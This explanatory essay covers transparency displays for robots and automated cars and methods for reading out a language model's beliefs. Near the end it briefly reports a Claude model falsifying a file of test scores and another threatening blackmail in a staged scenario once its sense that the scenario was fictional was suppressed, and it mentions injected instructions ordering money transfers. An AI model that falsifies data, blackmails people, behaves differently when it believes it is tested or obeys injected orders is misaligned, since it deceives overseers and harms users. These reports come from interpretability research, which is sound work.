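In one study, airline pilots reviewed an automated planner's proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. When the planner was more transparent, the pilots did less to verify its plans. This is the same drop in inspection as in the opening calculation, but observed in professionals. The pilots didn't necessarily miss more errors, because a clear plan may need less verification.

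In the other study, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the component it was controlling, and operators responded faster to problems and detected more of them. In the third, an agent ran a start-up of the whole plant, and two extra screens showed the agent's current and past activities. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations in the plant than those without them, and verified less of the system's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the new screens drew attention away from the plant, and that watching both the agent and the plant may have been too much for operators.

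### Four possible causes

A display could produce overtrust in several ways, and a designer would need to know which one is at work before changing anything.

People may take the display itself as a sign of competence. A robot that draws a neat map of a building, for example, seems to know the building. The rise in trust among users of the R5 phone app fits this explanation, as does the one group in the squad robot experiment, but neither study measured whether people missed errors as a result. The convoy results fit less well. RoboLeader's most trusted version showed the most information, but its least trusted version also gave reasons, and people accepted the most wrong suggestions when it gave no reasons. A bare instruction can evidently sound authoritative too, so removing a display because it looks too impressive might make overreliance worse.

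Wright and colleagues predicted that reasons would help up to a point, beyond which **information overload** would make people fall back on the agent's advice. Errors followed this pattern in the first experiment, but the measures of effort did not. People who saw the time as well as the reason reported no greater overall workload than people who saw only the reason, and they tended to feel less hurried and less frustrated. The time was a single number of hours, and the simulation paused while they decided. Wright and colleagues accept that higher workload alone probably doesn't explain the result.

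Overload looks more plausible in the second experiment, where the messages were much longer. Participants who received the longest messages spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds. People with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions. When RoboLeader gave its reasons, people with a good sense of direction understood the situation better, while people with a poor sense of direction understood it less well. An average across both groups could show no effect even though the display helped some people and overwhelmed others.

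A third possibility is that people respond to the form of an explanation and hardly notice whether it contains anything useful. The National Academies warn about such **empty explanations**, and the time of the report comes close to being one. Wright and colleagues told participants what the number meant but not how to use it, and when it was shown, trust rose and error detection fell.

However, the number meant something to some people. Twelve people in the first experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had seen the time. In the second experiment, three of the four people who made every decision correctly had seen it. Some people apparently worked out what to do with a six-hour-old report, while others found it ambiguous and deferred to RoboLeader. To tell an empty explanation from an ambiguous one, an experimenter could show another group a number with no bearing on the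 route, such as the message's serial number. If trust rose just as much, the presence of a number would be responsible rather than its meaning.

Finally, a display can cause **anchoring**, the tendency of a first figure or judgement to pull later ones towards it. A firefighter who sees the grey mark before she reaches the storeroom may need to hear more before going in than one who hears the voice first. The Army experiments cannot test this because RoboLeader always made its suggestion before people decided. Anchoring can't explain why the groups differed, since all of them saw a suggestion first. But it may help explain why people who were shown no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, even though they had all the information needed to reject them. Asking half of the participants to choose a route before seeing the suggestion would show how much the order matters.

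Decision times offer a little more evidence, since Wright and colleagues treat a quick decision as a possible sign of complacency because it suggests that the person didn't deliberate. People didn't accept wrong suggestions significantly faster than they rejected them in either experiment. The clearest hint of haste comes from the group with the best results. The few times people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion in the first experiment, they took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds in the group without reasons.

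### The cost of checking

All four explanations treat overreliance as a kind of mistake in thinking. Another view is that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, and that a display reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. Lee and See's observation that reliance depends partly on effort is consistent with this view.

The argument can be written as a rule. A person should check an agent's belief if

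*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the belief is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error stands, and *C* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the robot marks a corridor as clear, and a blocked corridor would delay the team by 20 minutes. (These numbers are invented too.) The firefighter can take 45 seconds to look for herself, which would reveal half of the blockages. Without a display, she thinks the robot is wrong about one corridor in ten. She therefore expects looking to save 0.10 × 0.50 × 20 minutes, or one minute, on average. This is more than the 45 seconds it takes, so she looks.

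With a display, checking would reveal 80% of the blockages, but the tidy map makes her think that the robot is wrong only 4% of the time. She therefore expects a check to save an average of 0.04 × 0.80 × 20 minutes, or about 38 seconds, and she walks on without checking. If the display also cuts the check to ten seconds, for example by showing her the robot's camera image of the corridor, she will check.

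The same display can therefore make people check more or less often, depending on how much it shortens a check and how much it reduces their doubt. The rule also distinguishes overtrust from reasonably skipping a check. If the robot really is wrong only 4% of the time, she is right to save her 45 seconds. If it is still wrong 10% of the time, the display has misled her, because a check is worth 96 seconds and takes only 45.

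The convoy results fit this account fairly well. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons had to work out which of the commander's messages mattered to a suggestion. Those who saw a reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device), had only one fact to check. They accepted far fewer wrong suggestions and took no longer to decide, about 7.5 seconds in both cases. Adding the age of the report made the check harder again, because participants had no rule for taking it into account. In the second experiment, the map already showed what RoboLeader had considered, so its reasons saved participants little work.

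The nuclear plant results also fit this explanation. An operator can compare the automation's activity with a valve at a glance when the information is beside the valve, but she has to look back and forth when it is on a separate screen. However, the agent in the third experiment also controlled the whole plant rather than single components, so the position of the information may not have caused the difference.

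None of these studies was designed to vary the effort a check takes, and an explanation based on effort is easy to fit to results that are already known. A reason might instead have helped by reminding people to think about a danger. A better test would keep the displayed belief the same and change only how long it takes to verify, for example by putting the commander's message on the same screen or three clicks away.

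The rule also implies that quick checks have limits. For a partner without independent evidence, such as the commander in the van, *q* is close to zero, so a check is worthless however quick it is. The display can change only his estimate of *p*, so it may persuade him without helping him find the error. And if the robot has been right about so many rooms that the firefighter believes it is never wrong, even a two-second glance will seem like a waste of time.

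To find out which of these problems a display has, an experimenter would need to measure separately how often people check a suggestion and how often they judge it correctly when they do. The convoy experiments recorded only the product of the two. When people who saw reasons rejected 81% of the wrong suggestions, they may have compared every suggestion with the commander's messages and misjudged about a fifth of the wrong ones. They may equally have compared only about four-fifths of the suggestions and judged all of those correctly. They would need clearer reasons in the first case and a prompt to check in the second.

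## What happens when a car shows its passengers what it perceives?

Checking a robot's map can slow a firefighter down, but someone riding in an automated car can check much of what the car perceives by looking through the windscreen. If the display outlines four pedestrians and she can see five, she finds the error in a second or two. She can take the wheel if the car still needs a driver, but a car that doesn't may have no controls within her reach. In that case, finding the error won't let her prevent an accident, though it may frighten her or teach her how far to trust the car.

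Passengers are unusual partners because they often have good evidence of the car's mistakes but can't act on them, whereas the firefighter could act on the robot's mistake if she had good evidence of it.

### What there is to show

An automated car builds a model of its surroundings from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Its software detects objects, predicts what each will do next, and then plans the car's manoeuvre. A display can show the detections, the predictions or the plan, and a passenger can check some of these more easily than others. She can immediately compare an outline around a cyclist with the cyclist. If the display shows a prediction that a pedestrian will cross, she has to wait and see or rely on her own guess. The planned path, like the search robot's route to the stairwell, shows what the car will do but not what it believes.

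Commercial cars already show passengers some of what they perceive. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the screens in Waymo's cars and in Teslas with Full Self-Driving. These screens show whether the car has recognised an object as a dog, a cat or a deer, and display an ambiguous white dot if it hasn't. The dot is useful because it shows passengers that the car has detected something but not identified it.

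People also form their own theories about what a car senses. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one user of a semi-automated car thought it stops when there are too many vehicles and pedestrians around it. Another thought it can't keep going when it has too little input, as on the empty roads of North Dakota and Montana. A display of detected objects would let both users test their theories by showing how much the car had picked up just before it stopped.

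### Outlines, predictions and a planned path

Mark Colley and his colleagues have done much of the research on these displays. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) displayed the output of *semantic segmentation*, in which software assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". The display colours each object by class.

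In the first study, 32 people watched videos of a simulated ride in which the colouring was perfect. They had more trust when the colours were on the windscreen than when they were on a tablet. People rated their situation awareness at 19.6 when both moving objects and signposts were coloured on the windscreen, compared with 16.3 without a display.

People also judged the car's abilities by what the display included. They thought it recognised signposts less well when the windscreen marked only moving objects, although the researchers had chosen to leave signposts out of that display. The one question with a correct answer was how far away the car could detect things. The average guesses were about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for static ones, and the true figure was 35 for both. The displays did not significantly change these guesses, so people felt better informed without measurably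 knowing more about the car's range.

The second study used a real video of a ride through the German city of Ulm and a real segmentation network, which made mistakes. The display's colours flickered as the network's classifications changed from frame to frame. The 41 viewers again rated their awareness higher with the display (21.0 compared with 16.6), but their trust barely changed (3.32 compared with 3.31). One viewer wrote that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and that they had trusted the car too much without it. But on average, viewers thought the car recognised objects better when they could see the flickering colours.

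Another viewer asked for less flicker. The researchers had deliberately kept the flicker because it shows where the network is unsure. A steadier picture would be more pleasant to watch but less faithful.

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) added the later stages in a larger study, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*. They showed 216 people in the United States a video of a ride through Ulm with detections, predictions, the planned path, any combination of these, or none. A circle above each pedestrian was dark blue if the software predicted the person would cross, light blue if it predicted they wouldn't, and yellow if it couldn't predict which. Arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles, turning from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain.

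| Display added | What viewers rated | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Mental workload (1–20) | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Predictions | "Recognises all pedestrians perfectly" (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Predictions | Too much on the display (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Planned path | Trust in the car (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Colley and colleagues conclude that people overtrust automated cars, since those who saw less of the software's workings often rated the car more highly. The second row of the table supports this conclusion, because viewers who saw no predictions tended to agree that the car recognised every pedestrian perfectly in every situation, which they had little reason to believe.

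The lower ratings could also mean that people disliked the display. Predictions cluttered the windscreen, and some were wrong. Viewers who saw them even rated the car's steering lower (5.6 compared with 6.0 out of 7), although the video showed the same driving. The researchers suggest a *halo effect*, in which an impression of one quality spreads to others. If so, part of the drop in confidence did not come from better judgement. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing some viewers a good network's output and others a poor network's. Calibrated viewers would rate the poor network lower than the good one, whereas viewers who were merely irritated would mark both down.

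The next study contradicted the finding on planned paths. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 280 and 238 people. The researchers found that showing the planned path raised trust, and that showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer. The second experiment used paths from a real prototype's software, whereas the researchers had drawn the vehicle paths by hand in the 2022 study. That might explain the reversal, but nobody has tested it. A 2026 paper from the same group obscures the conflict by citing the 2022 study as evidence that showing a planned path increases trust, which is the opposite of what the 2022 results show.

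### Tuning a display to raise trust

In the most recent of these studies, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) had 74 people take simulated rides on three days. The display had sixteen settings, including whether to colour detected objects and how transparent to make the colours. For some participants, an algorithm used their ratings of trust, safety, mental effort and appearance to choose new settings each day. Others kept the design they had at the end of the first day, and a control group had no display.

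In the group whose displays kept changing, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days. Perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. Overall trust was significantly higher in this group than in the group with fixed designs, but the day-by-day change in trust did not differ significantly between them.

This works as a way to make passengers comfortable, but it has a serious flaw as a way to calibrate trust. The algorithm gets a better score whenever trust goes up, whether or not that trust is warranted. Seven of the sixteen settings switch a whole element on or off. If flickering outlines worry a passenger, the algorithm can improve her ratings by removing them, which would also remove her chance of seeing that the car has missed a cyclist. The study does not show that this happened. Colley and colleagues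 acknowledge that they measured only subjective ratings and that the new designs could affect how people monitor the car.

A better target would be how much more a passenger trusts the car in scenes it perceives well than in scenes it perceives badly. An algorithm that maximised this difference would keep the flicker if it helped her tell the two kinds of scene apart.

### Why lower trust can be the better result

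Some displays show the car's uncertainty directly. Colley and colleagues (2021) summarise two 2013 studies that seem to disagree about how this affects trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars to show drivers how uncertain the car was. The drivers took control sooner when needed, but trusted the car less. Beller and colleagues displayed a simple human-like symbol when the car reached the limits of what it could handle. Their drivers also had more time left before a collision when they took over, and they trusted the car more.

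The two studies' findings match on what drivers did and differ only on how they felt. Both displays could be good, and drivers may have felt differently because a symbol that appears only when the car reaches its limits also reassures them whenever it is absent, while bars may constantly remind them that the car could fail.

Lower trust is an improvement if trust was too high. Suppose a car can handle eight stretches of road out of ten. Without a display, its driver trusts it on all ten and reacts late on the two difficult ones. With one, she relaxes on eight and keeps her hands ready on the other two. She is safer even though her average trust has fallen by a fifth, but a questionnaire at the end of the trip would record only the drop in trust.

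The average could fall by just as much if she became nervous on two easy stretches and still reacted late on the difficult ones. Researchers therefore have to compare her trust, or her takeovers, with the car's performance on each stretch. Early takeovers are evidence that a display works only if the car needed help, since an unnecessary takeover is a false alarm and can be dangerous.

Drivers who watch a dashboard for warnings spend less time watching the road. Kunze and colleagues addressed this with a strip of light at the edge of the driver's view and a vibrating seat. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reports that these reduced drivers' workload and improved their takeovers. But neither a light strip nor a row of bars shows the driver what the car is unsure about. Colley and colleagues argue for coloured outlines because they link the uncertainty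 to a particular object that the driver can look at. The vibrating seat is probably enough for an urgent takeover, but a passenger deciding whether the car has misread a junction needs the outlines.

### Confidence figures for pedestrians

Pedestrians can respond to a car's uncertainty by waiting on the kerb, which passengers can't do. Luo and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 26 people, who crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car. The car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped to let them pass. In two versions, a screen on the front also read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed no confidence figure and instead conveyed hesitation by braking, speeding up briefly and braking again, more abruptly when its confidence was low.

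People trusted the car more and felt safer with the figures than with the hesitant movement, and with high confidence than with low. The first comparison is hard to interpret because the car with the figure always braked smoothly, and no version braked smoothly without the figure. People may simply have disliked a car that sped up towards them.

The car also stopped every time, so a person who saw 20% and waited only lost a few seconds. The experiment therefore can't show whether the figure would help people stay out of danger. Nobody had explained the figure in advance, and four people took it for the battery level. Even those who understood it had to reconcile 20% confidence with a green crossing that signalled them to walk. Virtual reality would allow a safer and more informative test, in which the car sometimes fails to stop and the figure is lower on those occasions.

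### Wrong words on a safe ride

In these studies, people saw whatever errors the software happened to make, or none. Omeiza and colleagues instead controlled the number of errors. In their study, 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three automated rides in a driving simulator, each about four minutes long, in varying order. A voice announced what was on the road and explained the car's actions.

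On one ride the voice used vague wording. It called every car, bicycle or motorbike a "vehicle", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. This wording hid any classification errors. On the other two rides the wording was specific. On one of these, the voice made one wrong statement out of 22, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of its 24 statements were wrong. For example, it called a pedestrian a cyclist and said that a green traffic light was switched off.

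The errors did not affect the driving. The researchers had added them to the sentences afterwards, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During the ride, they could also press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
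|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The paper's abstract states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the results don't support this. Scores for the vague ride and the ride with one error were almost identical, with no significant difference. The introduction instead describes a drop in perceived safety between the ride with few errors and the one with many, which fits the averages. Even the full-point gap between the vague ride and the ride with many errors was not statistically significant.

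The result was clearer for anxiety, which was significantly higher on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. Passengers also wanted to take over significantly more on that ride than on the vague one, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. They could not act on this wish, because the researchers did not let anyone drive during the test rides.

These measurements record how people felt and don't show how many errors they noticed. Button presses come closest, but people could press because the steering wheel turned suddenly, or notice a wrong word and feel no need to press. The ride with 12 errors produced about three more presses than the ride with one. Many passengers clearly noticed something, though, because 25 of the 39 commented that the explanations on the 12-error ride were implausible.

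There is weak evidence that the errors made people watch the road more closely. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to, because they had to make sure the car was deciding correctly. On the ride with errors, people's gaze was also closest, on average, to that of a researcher who had kept watching the lane and the relevant traffic. But the comparison used only one person's gaze, and large deviations from it were also more frequent on that ride.

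The errors were only in the spoken explanations, so the explanations didn't faithfully describe what the car was acting on. When the voice said that a traffic light was switched off, the car still moved off correctly, as it would on green. A thoughtful passenger could have concluded that the car wasn't acting on what the voice said. The ratings therefore reflect reactions to a car that drove well but described its surroundings wrongly. Passengers might have reacted much more strongly, and with better reason, if the car had acted on the same false beliefs.

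### Should a car reveal that it took a van for a bus?

Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers would want to know about minor errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, when the car would brake for either. Knowing about such errors can help developers improve the software and remote operators judge when to step in, but the benefit to passengers is less obvious.

The best reason to show harmless errors is that they are evidence about the harmful ones. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the car's perception, perhaps because of a dirty camera. A healthy car gets 5% of its specific labels wrong, and a faulty one gets 50% wrong. (These error rates match the two specific rides, but the 10% is invented.) The odds of a fault are 1 to 9 at first, and one wrong label changes them to

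(1/9) × (0.50/0.05) = 10/9

which is a probability of 53%. If the car then labels two other objects correctly, the probability falls back to about 24%. One wrong label is a reason to pay attention, and a run of them is a reason to ask the car to stop. If the display says only "vehicle", both cars are nearly always right and she learns almost nothing. As with the robot's three looks from the same doorway, three wrong labels for the same van should count as little more than one.

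People seem to treat visible errors as a warning. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people watched real clips that stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident. They rated an accident as more likely and more dangerous in clips that showed computer-vision errors. All the clips led up to an accident, so their concern was justified, but the result doesn't show how often such errors would alarm people when no accident was coming.

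It is also hard to know in advance whether an error is harmless. Mistaking a bicycle for a motorbike may not change how a car brakes if the bicycle is stationary in its lane, but if the bicycle is moving, the car has to predict different speeds and turns from those of a motorbike.

On the other hand, a passenger who can't intervene has to endure her anxiety, and on a ride like those in the simulator she gains nothing from it. If she hears a dozen wrong labels and arrives safely each time, she may also learn to ignore the voice, even when it reveals that the car has failed to detect a child. The halo effect could also make her doubt the car's steering because of a label that has nothing to do with steering.

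Some labels may not belong in a belief display. If the planner treats vans and buses alike, the difference does not affect what the car does, and "large vehicle ahead" is specific enough. But calling a traffic light a "traffic sign" hides its colour, which decides whether the car stops. One participant on the vague ride asked to hear whether the light was red or green. A sensible default would therefore be to name things as specifically as the planner distinguishes them, and to let passengers switch on the full labels. Every version should still let passengers see when the car has missed an object, because they can spot these errors easily and the errors are seldom harmless.

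Manufacturers have a reason to use more general words. One participant in the simulator wrote that with words such as "road user", "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", because the explanation was correct. Colley and colleagues doubt that manufacturers will show customers displays that reveal a car's weaknesses. They suggest publishing videos of such displays online instead, so that people can see what the technology gets wrong before they ride in the car.

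## Can the beliefs of a neural network be read out faithfully?

The outlines on a car's windscreen come from a list of detected objects, which an engineer can copy onto a display. Many newer agents keep no such list. Suppose a large language model controls the search robot. The model takes in camera images and a text log of the search so far, turns them into *activations*, and uses these to produce the next action, such as "go to the stairwell". Activations are long lists of numbers that every layer of the network recalculates for each word, and none of these numbers is labelled with a belief such as "the storeroom is empty".

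Before colouring the storeroom grey, the engineer has to find out what the network believes about it. A *read-out* is a belief obtained from a neural network by questioning it or measuring its activations. Because a read-out is a measurement, it can misrepresent what the network believes even if the tablet displays it correctly. When the firefighter finds a false mark on her map, she can't tell whether the robot or the read-out is wrong.

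Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the robot is right about 95 rooms in 100, and the read-out reports its belief correctly 90% of the time. The tablet shows a false mark either when the read-out correctly reports a false belief or when it misreports a true one:

False beliefs, correctly reported: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

True beliefs, misreported: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

About two-thirds of the false marks would come from the read-out. In those cases, the firefighter would only be telling the robot what it already believed. The read-out would also hide one in ten of the robot's real errors by showing the truth in their place.

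### Asking the agent to write its map

One way to get a map is to ask the agent for it. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models explore simulated homes with three connected rooms and 12 objects. At each step, a model could turn, look, or go to an object it could see. It received images in one version of the test and short descriptions, such as "chair is front-left and near", in the other.

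After each step, the researchers prompted the model to write down the coordinates and facing direction of every object it had seen. They scored the final map on three things: the positions of the objects, the direction from each object to every other, and which way each one faced. The score for positions was

(*K*/*N*) × *e*^(−*RMSE*/*L*)

where *K* of the *N* objects are on the map, *RMSE* is the typical distance between the written and the true positions, and *L* is the size of the layout. A map that includes 9 of 12 objects and misplaces them by a fifth of *L* scores 0.75 × 0.82, or 61%.

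The table shows the results for two models from late 2025.

| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 32% | 52% | 80% | 81% |
| Positions | 42% | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| Facing directions | 20% | 32% | 91% | 93% |

With images, the models were about as accurate on facing directions as random guessing among four options. When Zhang and colleagues compared each of the models' maps with the one before, GPT-5.2 had made an object's position worse in 44% of checks, and Gemini 3 Pro in 38%. The researchers conclude that the models overwrite facts they had got right. That may be so, but many positions would also get worse if a model wrote down an unchanged belief slightly differently each time.

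In a further experiment, models given the true map answered about 95% of questions about the layout correctly, so a map in this form contains enough information to answer such questions. In another, the models wrote their own map before answering and did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal belief is richer or more accurate than the map it writes. If they are right, some of the errors a human partner found on such a map would not be errors in the model's belief.

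The maps are still informative. Models with better maps of a scene also answered more questions about it correctly, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 for images and 0.42 and 0.47 for text. Differences in map quality account for between a sixth and two-fifths of the differences in performance. These figures come from averaging five maps for each scene, so the single map on a partner's tablet would be a poorer guide.

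### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned four objects after a model had explored the home, then sent it back to find out what had changed. The models kept the old facing direction for 6% and 8% of the turned objects with text, but for 69% (GPT-5.2) and 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) with images. The researchers call this *belief inertia*, but some of it probably comes from errors in perception, since the models could hardly identify which way an object faced in the first place.

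Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, avoided this problem by using household games that consist entirely of text. An agent in such a game may read that there is a knife on the countertop and then go on looking for a knife. To find out what the agent believed, the researchers added a yes/no question to its log, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers read the scores for "yes" and "no", and subtracted the difference it shows when it gets the question without the log:

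belief = (yes − no, with the log) − (yes − no, without the log)

In an invented example, the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no" with the log, and 3.0 and 1.0 without it. The belief is 0.5 − 2.0, or −1.5, which counts as "no". The subtraction is sensible because some questions tend to get a "yes" whatever the log contains. But if the firefighter asked the robot this question, it would most likely answer "yes" while her tablet showed "no".

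The researchers examined 100 cases in which agents had ignored an observation. Before the relevant action, the agents didn't lean either way. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong, false belief about it. Seeing the result weakened this belief slightly but didn't reverse it. The length of the log didn't cause the problem, because 95% of the cases persisted when the researchers deleted all but the last two turns.

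They chose these cases because the agents had ignored something, so the results don't show how common belief inertia is. The agents they trained were also small, with at most three billion parameters. The much larger models in the text version of *Theory of Space* seldom kept an outdated belief, so capable agents may have this problem less often when the evidence is clear.

Belief inertia, where it occurs, is a good reason to show a partner the agent's conclusions as well as its input. Suppose the search robot now has a microphone, and its log contains the line "voice heard behind storeroom door". A firefighter who reads this will assume that the robot has taken the voice into account. She would need a read-out to discover that it still believes the room is empty.

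The evidence that this read-out is faithful is encouraging but limited. Wang and colleagues compared it with the next thought the agent wrote down. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". But both come from the same model, and the agent may act on something else. The researchers also added a description of the true situation to the log, after which the read-outs became correct and the agents completed more tasks. A clear description could help an agent in many ways, though, so this doesn't prove that the read-out had measured what was limiting the agent's performance.

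### Training a probe on activations

A *linear probe* bypasses the agent's words and works on its activations directly. To train one, an engineer gives the network many inputs for which the answer is known, such as logs from rooms that did or didn't contain a survivor, and saves the activations from one layer. The probe combines them into a score and turns the score into a probability:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *c*

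*P*(occupied) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

The *h* values are the activations. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until occupied rooms get high probabilities and empty rooms get low ones.

A real probe uses thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose training gives the probe weights of 2 and −2 and a constant of 0.

| Room | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score | Probability of a survivor |
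|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, occupied | 3 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Training, occupied | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Training, empty | 2 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Training, empty | 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| New room | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 65% |

The difference between the two activations separates the occupied rooms from the empty ones, though neither activation does so alone. Once trained, the probe needs only a few multiplications and additions, so the robot could run it for every room at every step.

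It is hard to know what the probe has learned to detect. If most of the occupied rooms in the training logs were smoky, the probe may respond to smoke rather than occupancy. An engineer can check for this by testing it on empty rooms with smoke and occupied rooms without smoke.

A deeper problem is that the labels describe the rooms, while the display is supposed to show the robot's beliefs about them. Suppose the robot's log mentions the voice but the robot ignores it. The activations probably contain some trace of the word "voice", and the probe can use that trace to correctly classify the room as occupied, even though the robot doesn't believe it is.

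### Truth, prediction and control

Researchers can test a read-out by checking whether it matches the truth, whether it predicts the agent's behaviour, and whether changing the internal state it is meant to measure changes that behaviour. The first check is the easiest but can be the most misleading.

Suppose the robot is right about 90 rooms in 100. A perfectly faithful read-out would match the truth 90% of the time, because it would reproduce the robot's ten mistakes. A probe that matched the truth in 98 rooms could reproduce at most two of those mistakes. In at least eight rooms, the tablet would show the truth while the robot acted on a false belief, and the firefighter would see nothing to correct. An engineer who chose the probe that most often matched the truth would therefore choose the one that hid the most of the robot's errors.

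The engineer could instead train the probe to predict what the robot will do, such as whether it will enter a room. This is closer to what the firefighter needs, but the probe could predict well without measuring any belief about survivors. For example, if the robot usually skips rooms when its battery is low, a probe that detects a low battery will predict many of its decisions. The correlation between written maps and correct answers has a similar weakness, since a confusing scene could make both the maps and the answers worse.

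Changing the internal state is a stricter test. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, did this for an assistant's trust in its user. (By this they mean acting on a claim that the assistant can't verify, which in a human partner would count as reliance.) They wrote 2,000 conversations with the help of a language model. Each had two helpful replies, only one of which depended on something the user had claimed, such as a professional qualification. From these they learned a list of numbers *v* for each layer of the network, which they added to its activations:

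new activations = *h* + α*v*

All six models tested relied more on users' claims when α was positive and less when it was negative. The effect extended to agents that encountered malicious instructions hidden in retrieved data, such as an order to transfer money. Setting α to −2 reduced the success rate of such attacks on one model from 34% to 7%.

These results show that the activations influence behaviour, but they don't provide a way to display how much an assistant trusts its user. Lasnier and colleagues chose *v* because it changed the replies, and they acknowledge that it may also capture related features such as doubt. They also learned a separate list to add while the model was writing its reply, which had a similar effect but pointed in a largely different direction. More than one change can therefore make an assistant trusting, and none of them is necessarily what normally makes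 it trusting. To justify a display, an experimenter has to read a pattern in the activations, change that same pattern, and show that the behaviour changes accordingly.

### Reading the words a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come close to this with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change to the activations *h* in one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

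*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying the activations by *J* and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what the model is disposed to say, now or later. The method uses no labels, so it can't learn the truth from them as a probe can.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments, which used the company's own Claude models. In one, Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" before Claude answered "8". This alone proves little, because the word might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. So the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude answered "6". When they replaced "France" with "China" in the same way, Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency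 all changed to match.

Another of these experiments shows the limits of such a read-out. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The read-out was faithful to Claude's answers about the language but irrelevant to how it continued the text. Similarly, a search robot's report that the storeroom is occupied might agree with the lens while something else in the network steers the robot to the stairs.

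The lens has other weaknesses as a belief display. Gurnee and colleagues note that in its basic form it covers only concepts that the model can express as a single *token* (a word or part of a word), and that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If the tablet showed "survivor" and "storeroom", the robot might believe that a survivor is in the storeroom, or it might have just ruled that out.

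Researchers have to fill such gaps by interpretation. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a file of test scores, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic thinks likely reflects an intention to make the fake data look plausible. A second example is stronger because the researchers also changed the patterns they had read, and the model's behaviour changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario designed to tempt it to blackmail an executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

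Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, so independent checks would be valuable. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Whether seeing such a list of words helps users judge a model better is a separate question.

### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. People can read this text without a decoding tool, but it may not faithfully display the model's beliefs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that carries the influence of the prompt to the answer. If information can reach the answer by another route, the text may leave out what decided the answer.

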